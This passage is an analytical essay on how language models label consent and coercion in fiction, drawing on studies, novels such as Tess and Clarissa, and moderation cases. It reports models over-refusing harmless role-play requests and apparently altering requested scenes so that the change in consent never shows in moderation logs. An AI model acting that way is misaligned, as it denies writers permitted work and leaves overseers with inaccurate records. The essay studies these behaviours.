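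GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five models varied a great deal. The table shows how often those five declined, and how often they described the tracking as control, for three of the languages and three of the boyfriend's four reasons:

| Language | Declined the letter | Named control: he loves her | Named control: he wants to protect her | Named control: an ex cheated on him |
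|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 64% | 61% | 54% |
| Hindi | 36% | 53% | 83% | 40% |
| Chinese | 20% | 60% | 70% | 63% |

In Hindi, the models identified the man's behavior as controlling twice as often when he claimed to be protecting the woman as when he had a sad story about an ex, though his behavior was the same in both cases. The differences within English were small enough to be chance. The Hindi result is worrying for fiction because novelists often give controlling characters sympathetic histories. If such a history changes how a model classifies a character's behavior, and not just his motives, the model will mislabel the scenes in which the author has done the most to explain him.

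In Chinese, the five models pointed out the control about as often as in English when the boyfriend's reason was love, but they declined to write the letter far less often. Some evidently described the situation correctly and still wrote the letter. So whether a model will write something is poor evidence of whether it recognises coercion.

A good deal of other research measures what models are willing to produce, which is not evidence about their judgment, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to tell whether a fictional character consents. Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, sent four models 20 requests to role-play as a girlfriend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all of them, including one about watching a sunset, while the other three models accepted some. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, found that refusals to write justifications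 of abuse depended more on the relationship between the people than on the history of consent.

Chang and colleagues' figures have a similar limit. The woman didn't ask whether her boyfriend was controlling her, so the study counts only models whose replies raised the subject unprompted. The other models might have answered correctly if she had asked.

### How people and models argue about sexism

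Models may also reach judgments differently from people. In *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) collected 101 ambiguous descriptions of possible everyday sexism from online forums. They showed each of 104 people five or six of the descriptions and asked whether each one was sexist and why. They put all 101 descriptions to four models three times.

People and GPT-4 answered "sexist" at similar rates, 53 and 56 per cent, but people answered "not sexist" 38 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 12 per cent. GPT-4 more often said that it depended, in 22 per cent of its answers against 6 per cent of people's. Their reasons differed even more, with people mentioning harm to the person on the receiving end in 15 per cent of their answers and GPT-4 in 82 per cent.

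The researchers discarded about 40 per cent of the human answers as nonsensical or incomplete, so the remaining ones may not represent all participants. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may produce quite different arguments. GPT-3, the oldest, answered "not sexist" more often than people did. Tests of newer models should compare the whole range of answers. If a platform checked only how often a model answers "coerced", it could miss that readers who disagree with the label answer "consensual" while the model answers "it depends".

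### Stories and role-play

A direct test would give models scenes from fiction, ask whether the characters consent, and compare the answers with those of careful readers of the same pages. Such tests are hard to find for short stories or role-play, and there may be none for whole novels. All the studies above used brief accounts without an unreliable narrator, an earlier agreement, or a safe word revealed many chapters later.

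Famous novels would be a poor choice for such a test, and an unpublished story would test reading more fairly. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 400 books, half of which people had tried to have removed from American schools or libraries. The models almost always answered, although they were given only the titles and authors. A model asked to label a chapter of *Lolita* could likewise rely on what critics have written about Humbert and get the label right without using the chapter's text.

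Role-play also involves the consent of a real person. If a player types "stop", either the player or their character may be speaking. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to their assigned roles, includes a rule about this for a model playing a villain in a fantasy game. The model must stay in character during ordinary conflict in the story, but calm things down at once if the player uses the safe word "lantern", reports discomfort or asks to stop. Treating the safe word as a weakness that the villain can exploit counts as a clear breach.

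This is the same as THE GAME, but much easier because the instructions include the code word. The rule protects the player but gives no guidance on whether the player's character consents, so a model could follow it perfectly and still misread every scene in the story.

### Extracting the facts before judging

Without a direct test, a platform can still arrange the work so that people can find the mistakes. One way is to have the model extract the relevant facts before it judges them. The procedure has four steps:

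1. The model lists who proposes what, what will happen after a refusal, what other options there are, any words or acts of refusal or agreement, and any reported thoughts. It also notes the frame, meaning who is telling the story and whether the characters are playing a game.
2. It quotes a passage for each entry, and writes "not stated" where it finds none.
3. A separate session receives the list and a written definition, and chooses a label.
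4. The output includes the label, how sure the model is, and which missing fact would change the answer.

The instructions for the first step, like a guide for human annotators, should avoid words such as "forced" and "threatened". For example, "What does he say will happen if she refuses?" is a safer question than "Does he threaten her?"

Here is the first pass over THE RENT, with its landlord and tenant, and THE NARRATOR, with its silent employee.

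| What to extract | THE RENT | THE NARRATOR |
|---|---|---|
| What one character asks of the other | Sex: "unless she sleeps with him" | Not stated |
| What will happen after a refusal | Eviction: "he will do it" | Not stated |
| Other options | Not stated | Not stated |
| Refusal | Not stated | Not stated; she is "silent throughout" |
| Agreement | She complies: "and she does" | Not stated |
| Reported thoughts | None | "She plainly wanted him", according to the man |
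| Power | He has "every legal right to evict her" | She is "his employee" |
| Frame | A narrator outside the story; no sign of a game | The man tells it, and "his is the only account" |

Suppose the platform says that a character validly consents to sex if she is willing and shows it, is able to choose, and isn't agreeing in order to avoid a penalty that the other character has tied to sex, such as losing her home or job.

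**THE RENT** is labeled coerced under the definition because the landlord makes sex the condition for not evicting the tenant, and she complies right after he tells her this. His legal right to evict her doesn't affect the label, because the definition doesn't mention it. The scene doesn't show why she complies, so the output should add that evidence she wanted him anyway could change the label.

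If the platform later decides that coercion also requires the lack of a reasonable alternative, only the third step has to run again. The label becomes "unclear", because we don't know whether the tenant has somewhere else to live. Under a rule that covers only physical force, the label becomes "not coerced". That rule also provides an easy test, since a model that still outputs "coerced" is not applying the definition, as often happened with the small model in Mishra and colleagues' experiment.

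**THE NARRATOR** is harder to judge. The list doesn't establish that the two of them slept together, though a model that went directly to a label might well have assumed it. Even if the full chapter makes clear that they did, there is no sign that the employee agreed, and the only evidence about her state of mind is a claim by a man who would like it to be true. But the passage contains no penalty either, and she may have agreed silently, with a gesture the man didn't mention.

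The label should therefore be "unclear", with a note that only the narrator's word supports consent. The note is more useful than the label because a moderator can use it to look for the employee's own account, and a platform that only adds warnings may decide that the note is enough to justify one.

The model can also say how confident it is in a label, such as 80 per cent, but that figure means little until someone has checked it. Careful readers applying the same definition should agree with about 80 per cent of the labels the model gives at that confidence. If they agree with only 60 per cent, the model is overconfident and the platform should adjust the figure.

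Quotations are easier to check because an ordinary program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the book, which catches invented evidence. The program can't confirm that the words support the entry. If the narrator of THE RENT remarks ironically that the tenant was "perfectly at liberty to refuse", a model could quote those words accurately in support of the wrong entry, "she was free to refuse". A list of facts also doesn't show how the model arrived at them, since it could have chosen a label first and then looked for passages to fit.

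Separating the two sessions also has a drawback. The session that chooses the label doesn't receive the prose, so a romantic tone can't sway it directly, but it can't correct a misreading either. This problem is worse with long books. If the model extracts facts one chapter at a time, it may omit the wife's remark about Lisbon in THE GAME, because the explanation comes later. The model needs to read to the end and then reread the scene.

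### Wording, refusals and answers that never vary

Small changes to a question can change a model's answer. When Yu and colleagues asked for a neutral library note on why a book had been challenged, the models' replies contained warnings 19 percentage points more often for challenged books than for the others. When they asked for the most controversial or explicit scenes in the same books, warnings were 1.5 points less frequent for the challenged books. A platform should therefore ask its question in several ways before trusting any one answer.

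Details that should not matter can also have large effects. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), four models judged disputes described by one of the people involved. Changing the other person from a man to a woman multiplied the odds that the model would blame the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model. If a model had a 20 per cent chance of blaming the narrator in a dispute with a man, its chance in the same dispute with a woman would be about 40 per cent at the low end of that range and 70 per cent at the high end.

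One can test whether a consent classifier has this problem by giving THE RENT a male tenant and a female landlord and checking whether the label changes. The extracted list offers a partial remedy, because a program can replace the characters' names and pronouns with "A" and "B" before the list goes to the second session. But the first session still uses the original text, and its list may include less of what happened to the man than it would for a woman.

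Models can also fail by refusing to answer, and how often they do so depends heavily on the task. Yu and colleagues counted only 30 refusals in 40,800 replies, but they were asking about published books. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), Claude Fable 5, a much newer model than any they tested, refused 16 times to answer a question about the abuse of a woman and never refused one about torture. A platform needs to record refusals as a separate category. If it counts them as "coerced", it will flag stories that the model never judged, and if it drops them from its test set, the score will improve because some of the hardest scenes have been removed.

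When a model does answer, it may give the same answer every time to a question that divides people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a small example in which GPT-4o and Claude rated someone who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who did the same. Both models disapproved, but GPT-4o's ratings varied, while most of Claude's were the lowest possible.

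If one model answered "coerced" all twenty times it was asked about Ruth and Owen, that wouldn't justify reporting 100 per cent confidence. Asking it twenty times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking twenty people, and five careful readers might still split three to two. Likewise, running more of Arbel's sessions gives a more precise estimate of how those models respond, but it doesn't add any people to the sample. Personas may help by varying the answers, as long as someone has checked that they vary the way real readers' answers do.

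Consistent answers are useful when a platform applies a prescribed rule, because it wants to treat every author the same way. They become a problem when the platform presents them as evidence that readers agree.

Using several models reveals some of the disagreement. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had models from three companies label 32,460 conversations as safe or unsafe and identify the kind of harm in the unsafe ones. All three gave identical answers for 20,133 conversations (62 per cent), and human judges decided the rest. A fiction platform could do the same with consent and send human judges the scenes on which the models differ. It should also send them a random sample of the scenes on which the models agree, because three models that learned from the same romances may all mistake a character's racing pulse for consent.

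## What one label does to morally complex fiction

When models disagree about a scene, a platform can send it to human judges. For some novels this won't settle the label, because critics who know the book very well have argued about the same scene for decades.

### Tess and the night in the Chase

In Thomas Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* (1891), Tess, a poor country girl of about seventeen, goes to work for the family of Alec d'Urberville, who pursues her. One night he takes her on his horse into a wood called the Chase and leaves her to rest while he looks for the way. When he comes back, she is asleep with tears on her lashes. He kneels beside her, and the narrator then describes the trees and asks where her guardian angel was. Tess stays with Alec for some weeks, then leaves him and has a child, who dies.

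A platform that treats all characters under 18 as unable to consent could classify the scene by Tess's age alone. Critics instead argue about whether Alec rapes Tess or seduces her, and Hardy's revisions gave both sides evidence. In a magazine version, he replaced the scene with a sham marriage, which Tess later describes to her mother. According to an essay on The Victorian Web, he regretted this and wrote that he would restore the "seduction pure & simple" of his manuscript. But Gribble reports in *Postmodern Tess* that in the first book edition Alec gives her alcohol from a druggist's bottle, and that Hardy removed the bottle in 1892.

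The 1892 edition also adds two passages that support opposite readings. In one, a field worker remarks that "a little more than persuading" had to do with the baby, and that people heard sobbing in the Chase. In the other, Tess remembers that Alec took advantage of her helplessness, and that she was then "stirred to confused surrender awhile".

| Version | What the reader learns | Likely label, leaving her age aside |
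|---|---|---|
| Magazine serial, 1891 | Alec tricks Tess with a sham marriage | Depends on whether his lie invalidates her agreement |
| First book edition, 1891 | He gives her alcohol from a druggist's bottle | Non-consensual |
| 1892 edition | No bottle, but reports of sobbing and a memory of "confused surrender" | Disputed |

A classifier could therefore reach a clear answer for one edition but not the next, even though most people would consider them the same novel.

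The Victorian Web essay argues that Alec seduced Tess rather than raped her. Tess thinks of him as "her seducer", and she chooses to stay with him afterwards. She is also not timid. Earlier in the book, when he tries to get a second kiss, she climbs down from his carriage and walks the remaining five or six miles. The essay argues that she would have resented a rape fiercely and told him so.

William Davis thinks Alec first rapes Tess and later seduces her, because she is asleep at first and English law presumed that a sleeping woman could not consent. The essay's counterargument is that nobody with Tess's character would give in to a man who had just raped her.

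Davis has the stronger argument. People do sometimes stay with someone who has assaulted them, and Tess's family depends on Alec, who has just given her father a new horse. More importantly, nothing Tess agreed to in the following weeks can make what he did on the first night consensual. But Davis has to assume that she was still asleep, and Hardy never mentions whether she woke. Hardy's letter doesn't settle this either. Spampinato and Thierauf point out in *Rape* that Victorians often called rape "seduction," which made violence sound like romance.

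Other critics have tried to avoid choosing. Ian Gregor concluded in 1974 that the encounter is "both a seduction and a rape". Ellen Rooney accused him of a double standard, and argued that the novel can't separate the two because Hardy can't let Tess speak about what she wanted. Kristin Brady noticed that the narrator withdraws from Tess's mind at the most important moments of her life. Asahata (2008), in *The Rhetoric of Defense*, adds that Tess confesses what happened three times, once to her mother and twice to her husband, and that the narrator leaves out what she says each time. Asahata thinks the narrator does this to win the reader's sympathy for her. The dispute has continued, for example in Qi's *Tess Too?* (2021), which returns to the scene in the light of the #MeToo movement.

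A yes-or-no label merges the night in the Chase with the weeks that follow, although the evidence about them is quite different. It also hides the fact that Hardy leaves out the one detail that would settle whether Tess consented on the first night. If Lewis is right about fictional truth, that question may have no answer.

Spampinato and Thierauf complain more generally that critics too often read like judges. They call this "adjudicative reading" and think it repeats an old fault of rape law by giving more weight to the experience of the accused than to the victim's. A consent classifier does much the same thing automatically. But their remedy is to broaden the meaning of "rape" to cover many kinds of sexual violence, and an annotator who adopted that meaning would have less trouble labelling the Chase. Their complaint is therefore a better argument against narrow labels than against labels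 in general.

### Clarissa and consent after the fact

Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa* (1748) looks much easier to label. Lovelace rapes Clarissa while she is drugged and unconscious, so the scene is non-consensual whether consent is a state of mind, a communication or both.

In an essay in *Misogyny, Misandry, and Misanthropy* (Bloch and Ferguson, 1989), Frances Ferguson examines how the law decides whether someone consented. Because mental states are hard to prove, the law defines in advance what will count as one. It treats a "yes" from someone below the age of consent as a "no", and it treats an unconscious person as not consenting. In Ferguson's view, such rules substitute a legally defined mental state for the person's actual one. She argues that Richardson built the psychological novel on the gap between the two, because the law counts Clarissa as having "resisted" at a time when she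 had no thoughts at all.

This is less of a paradox than Ferguson suggests. Consent is something a person gives, and a person can fail to give it without being in any particular state of mind, so the rule about unconsciousness is factually correct. Her point works better for the age of consent, where a person may agree but the law disregards it. It also applies to a labelling guide that counts any earlier agreement as consent, since readers may think the label describes what a character wanted that night.

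Ferguson describes how Lovelace tries to obtain Clarissa's consent after he has raped her, and how she rejects every attempt. He complains that his success is incomplete because "the will, the consent" is missing. He offers marriage and tries to persuade her that they are already married. He hopes for a pregnancy, which some legal writers had treated as proof that a woman consented. He also argues that she had in effect agreed by running away with him and living in the same house.

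So "non-consensual" is the right label for the rape, but much of the rest of this very long novel is about the man's attempt to change that label and the woman's refusal to let him. A program that weighed outward signs could even produce the label he wants. Other characters take the two for husband and wife, and a system that treats the word "wife" as a reassuring sign, as the Polish one did, would count that in his favour.

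### Two narrators who avoid the word

In J. M. Coetzee's *Disgrace* (1999), David Lurie, a professor in Cape Town, goes uninvited to the flat of Melanie Isaacs, his twenty-year-old student. She tells him "not now". He carries on, and she stops resisting and turns her face away. The narrator, who stays close to Lurie's thoughts throughout, describes the encounter as "Not rape, not quite that, but undesired nevertheless, undesired to the core."

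The facts are fairly clear. Melanie refuses, Lurie has power over her marks, and nothing suggests that she changes her mind. Under the Canadian rules the scene is non-consensual, and most careful readers would probably agree. It is unclear whether "not quite that" is an honest attempt to name something for which Lurie has no word, or an excuse.

Later in the book, three men rape Lurie's daughter Lucy, and this time Lurie readily calls it rape. He wants her to tell the police, but she won't. The critic Lucy Valerie Graham pointed out in 2003 that the novel hides both women's experience from the reader. The label "non-consensual" is correct for both scenes, but two identical labels don't show that the novel invites readers to compare the scenes, or that Lurie would reject the label for the first. Labelling the first scene "consensual" would be worse, because it would treat Lurie's excuse as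 fact.

Offred, the narrator of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* (1985), also avoids the word, but she is the victim. In the state of Gilead, fertile women have to bear children for powerful men, and a woman who refuses can end up clearing toxic waste until it kills her. When Offred considers what to call the monthly ceremony in which her Commander has sex with her, she decides that "rape" doesn't cover it because she signed up for it: "There wasn't a lot of choice but there was some".

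This is coercion on Wertheimer's test, because the state threatens Offred with something it has no right to do and leaves her no reasonable alternative. In Westen's terms, her consent is factual but not valid. The label "coerced" is right despite Offred's remark, since a character can be wrong about whether her own consent is valid. But the label leaves out why she makes the remark. She may be holding on to the idea that she still decides something, or she may have learned to describe her life as the regime would, and readers can believe both.

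Another scene in the same book has no correct label. Offred describes her first night with Nick, the Commander's driver, and then admits she made it up. She tells it again differently and adds, "It didn't happen that way either." A classifier that labels scenes one at a time would give each version a label, though the narrator has withdrawn both.

### The flattening argument

Critics of consent labels could use these novels in an argument like this:

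1. Some works leave it open whether a character consents, often on purpose.
2. A classifier that must answer "consensual" or "non-consensual" closes the question.
3. So it misdescribes those works.
4. People and programs act on labels, by warning readers, restricting a book, removing it or refusing to write it.
5. So readers get a false idea of those works, and may lose access to some of them.

Premise 1 is true of fewer works than one might expect. It fits the night in the Chase and Offred's two stories about Nick. It doesn't fit the rape in *Clarissa*, and it fits *Disgrace* only if one thinks the facts are unclear as well as the word. The phrase "on purpose" isn't essential, because even if Hardy thought he had written a plain seduction, the 1892 text still leaves out whether Tess woke.

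The argument can be extended to the other cases, because even an accurate label can leave out what matters most about a scene. Since this is true of every label, the extended argument works only if readers are likely to take a consent label for a summary. Shelving *Clarissa* under "English fiction" leaves out even more, and nobody complains, because nobody takes a shelf mark for a summary. Readers probably are likely to take a consent label for one, since "non-consensual" sounds like a verdict on the characters.

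Premise 2 depends on what answers the classifier may give, and premise 4 depends on what happens after it answers. Most replies to the argument concern one of these two premises.

### A warning is not an interpretation

On AO3's model, someone who warns that *Tess* may contain rape does not take a side between Davis and his opponents. Many people read one of the novel's scenes as rape, and readers who would rather avoid such scenes can learn that from the warning.

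This reply works only while the label is used as a warning. Suppose a platform stores the same judgment in its database as "non-consensual: yes", and a year later another team uses that entry to decide which books to hide from search. That team would be treating a caution about *Tess* as a finding, even though nobody had reread the novel.

Readers have good reasons to want warnings. A survivor of rape may want to choose when to read about it, and a reader on a fan-fiction site may be choosing among thousands of stories. In a 2023 meta-analysis of a dozen experiments, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand and no less upset afterwards, and had little effect on whether they avoided the material. The second finding equally weakens the case that warnings protect people and the fear that they drive readers away from difficult books, but neither finding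 shows that readers are wrong to want the choice.

### "Dubious" as a label

One can also reject premise 2 by adding a third label. Fan-fiction writers have long used one, "dubcon" (dubious consent), and Popova argues that the stories under that label are among the most careful treatments of consent.

Popova begins by arguing that public debate concentrates on the clearest cases, such as that of Brock Turner, an American student whom two men caught assaulting an unconscious woman, and pays less attention to cases in between. The psychologist Nicola Gavey calls common ideas about normal sex the "cultural scaffolding of rape". These ideas can make it hard for people to recognise that they have been wronged. Popova thinks that fan fiction helps its readers and writers, most of whom are women or nonbinary, to examine such ideas. An early example is Barbara Wenk's *One Way Mirror*, a *Star Trek*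 novel from the days when fans sent one another typed copies by post. It explores what it is like to depend on a partner for money and social standing. If a classifier had to label the novel's central relationship "consensual" or "non-consensual", neither label would convey that dependence.

Graybill (2019) asks for something similar in the study of much older texts. *Fuzzy, Messy, Icky* criticises readings of rape stories in the Hebrew Bible that depend on consent, and proposes starting from the three words of its title instead.

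Popova belongs to the community under study, and describes what the stories offer without measuring what readers take from them. A darker group of stories on the same site gives a very different impression. Jaros and Szczepaniak (2026), in *Romanticization of Sexual Violence and Sexual Education among Adolescents*, examined fifteen AO3 stories about Richard Ramirez, a real serial killer and rapist. They found that the stories made violence attractive in several ways. The writers dwell on the killer's looks, have a woman find his anger exciting, or describe her body as responding against her will. Jaros and Szczepaniak use the phrase "consent without consent" for scenes that present a physical reaction, silence or compliance as agreement. In one such scene, the woman complies with a gun at her head.

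The researchers worry that such stories teach young readers that a refusal is ambiguous. The study can't show this, because it examined no readers. It also can't show how common such stories are, because the researchers chose a fandom devoted to a man famous for sexual violence. They report that seven of the fifteen stories had no tags, but a story without tags may still have carried one of AO3's compulsory warnings. Even so, the passages they quote leave little doubt that some of these stories eroticise coercion.

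The scene with the gun also shows how a third label can go wrong. The woman is clearly coerced. The story may be inviting readers not to mind, but that concerns whether it endorses the coercion. If an author tagged the scene "dubcon", or a classifier chose "unclear" because the narration was romantic, the label would make clear coercion look ambiguous. Requiring a reason for the label would expose the mistake. For *Tess*, the reason could be that the text doesn't say whether she woke, but there is no such reason for the scene with the gun.

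Jaros and Szczepaniak recommend that teachers use fan fiction and young adult novels to discuss consent, because teenagers are reading them anyway. They don't want anyone to remove the stories. This position is closer to Popova's than their findings might suggest.

The same book can support opposite readings. Speese (2024) argues in *Came for the Smut, Stayed by Consent* that Sarah J. Maas's fantasy romances teach their readers about consent. In the first book of one series, the heroine, Feyre, falls in love with the overprotective Tamlin. In the second, *A Court of Mist and Fury*, he surrounds her with guards, stops her leaving the grounds and wrecks a room in a rage. She comes to see this as abuse and leaves him. A classifier given only the first book might reasonably label it as romanticising a controlling man, but that label would look hasty in light of the second.

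But Rhysand, the man Feyre turns to, first gets her into his house through a bargain. He heals her fatal injury on condition that she spends one week a month at his court. Speese rightly puts "agrees" in quotation marks, since Feyre would otherwise die. A reader could say that the series condemns Tamlin's control and excuses Rhysand's. Speese acknowledges that Rhysand manipulates Feyre, but thinks the contrast with Tamlin matters more. A single label for the series could describe only one of the two relationships.

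### What has happened, and what people predict

In 2023 a school district in Mason City, Iowa, decided to remove nineteen titles from its libraries, including *A Court of Mist and Fury* and *The Handmaid's Tale*. A new state law barred school libraries from holding books that describe a sex act. The district had too many books for its staff to read in time, so it took titles that people had often challenged elsewhere and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained a description of a sex act. If the answer was yes, the district put the book on the removal list.

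This is the clearest documented case of a language model's label leading to the removal of serious fiction. The model was not very consistent. When the magazine *Popular Science* asked ChatGPT about the same nineteen titles in slightly different words, it put only four in its category for explicit or sexual content. But the case isn't evidence about consent labels, because nobody asked about consent. The model only made the law quicker to apply, and the law made no allowance for how a book describes a sex act. A perfect consent classifier would therefore have saved none of the books, including *The Handmaid's Tale*, which does describe a sex act.

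Two older cases show how acting on a broad label, without reading the material it covers, can harm survivors and queer writers. In 2007 the blogging site LiveJournal suspended about 500 journals, largely because of words such as "rape" and "incest" in the lists of interests on their profiles. The suspended journals included support groups for survivors, fan-fiction communities and a group that discussed *Lolita*. The company apologised and restored many of them. In 2009 thousands of books, many of them on gay and lesbian subjects, lost their sales rankings on Amazon and became harder to find. Amazon blamed a cataloguing error that affected 57,310 titles. Neither company used anything like a modern classifier, and a current model would be much less likely to mistake a survivors' group for a group of abusers.

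There is less evidence so far about Wattpad's new rules. Some authors did move to AO3, a real effect, but their move shows what they expected Wattpad to do, not what it did. Keisha D also argues that vague rules make writers censor themselves, by cutting intimate scenes until a story is sure to pass, and that survivors lose a safe way to make sense of what happened to them. Both claims are plausible, but the article names no writer who has done this and no survivor's story that Wattpad has removed. The notes to the Center for Online Safety and Liberty's podcast *Beyond the Filter* (2026) are more cautious, warning that vague standards can leave queer creators "particularly exposed". That is a prediction, but the LiveJournal and Amazon cases give some reason to take it seriously.

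Self-censorship is hard to document because the missing scenes leave no trace. Researchers could compare stories the same authors posted before and after August 2026, or ask authors what they cut. Wattpad could help by publishing how often authors appeal when it removes a story for coercion, and how often they win.

### What a mistake costs

The same wrong label can be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on what the platform does with it.

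| Result | If the label is wrong | If the classifier misses a scene | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Readers get a needless caution, or learn part of the plot | Someone reads a scene they wanted to avoid | The author, in a minute |
| Age limit | Teenagers lose the book but adults keep it | A young reader finds it | The school or platform, if somebody complains |
| Removal | Nobody can read it there, and the author may lose income | A story that breaks the rule stays up | A moderator, if the author appeals |
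| A model's refusal to write | The scene may never exist | The model writes something its developer bars | The user, by rewording the request or changing models |

These costs bear directly on the threshold. Suppose *p* is the probability that a label is right, *c* is the cost of acting on it when it is wrong, and *m* is the cost of failing to act when it is right. Acting is better than doing nothing when

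p × m > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (c + m)

If a missing warning is five times as bad as a needless one, the platform should warn whenever *p* is above 1/6. If wrongly removing a novel is four times as bad as wrongly leaving it up, the platform should remove the novel only when *p* is above 4/5. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about what they should be.

Suppose careful readers split evenly over *Tess*, and the platform sets *p* to 0.5. It would then add a warning and leave the book up, without anyone having to decide what happened in the Chase. If the story leaves the matter open, 0.5 roughly measures the share of readers who would want the warning, but it isn't a probability. The platform could not use it to justify removal, because removing a book for breaking a rule is unfair to its author when there is no fact about whether the book broke it.

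A model's refusal is hard to place on this scale. Each refusal does little harm, because the writer can try again or write the scene unaided. But there is no finished text to examine, so the writer can't show that the scene would have condemned what it depicts. And if many writers use the same few models, one mistaken rule affects all of them.

A model might also comply but change the scene. Asked for a chapter like the one in Melanie's flat, it could have her agree first, or have the professor realise his mistake and leave. Researchers could test how often models do this by asking for scenes in which consent is unclear and having readers judge the results. A moderation log would not show the change, because it would record only that the model had answered the request.
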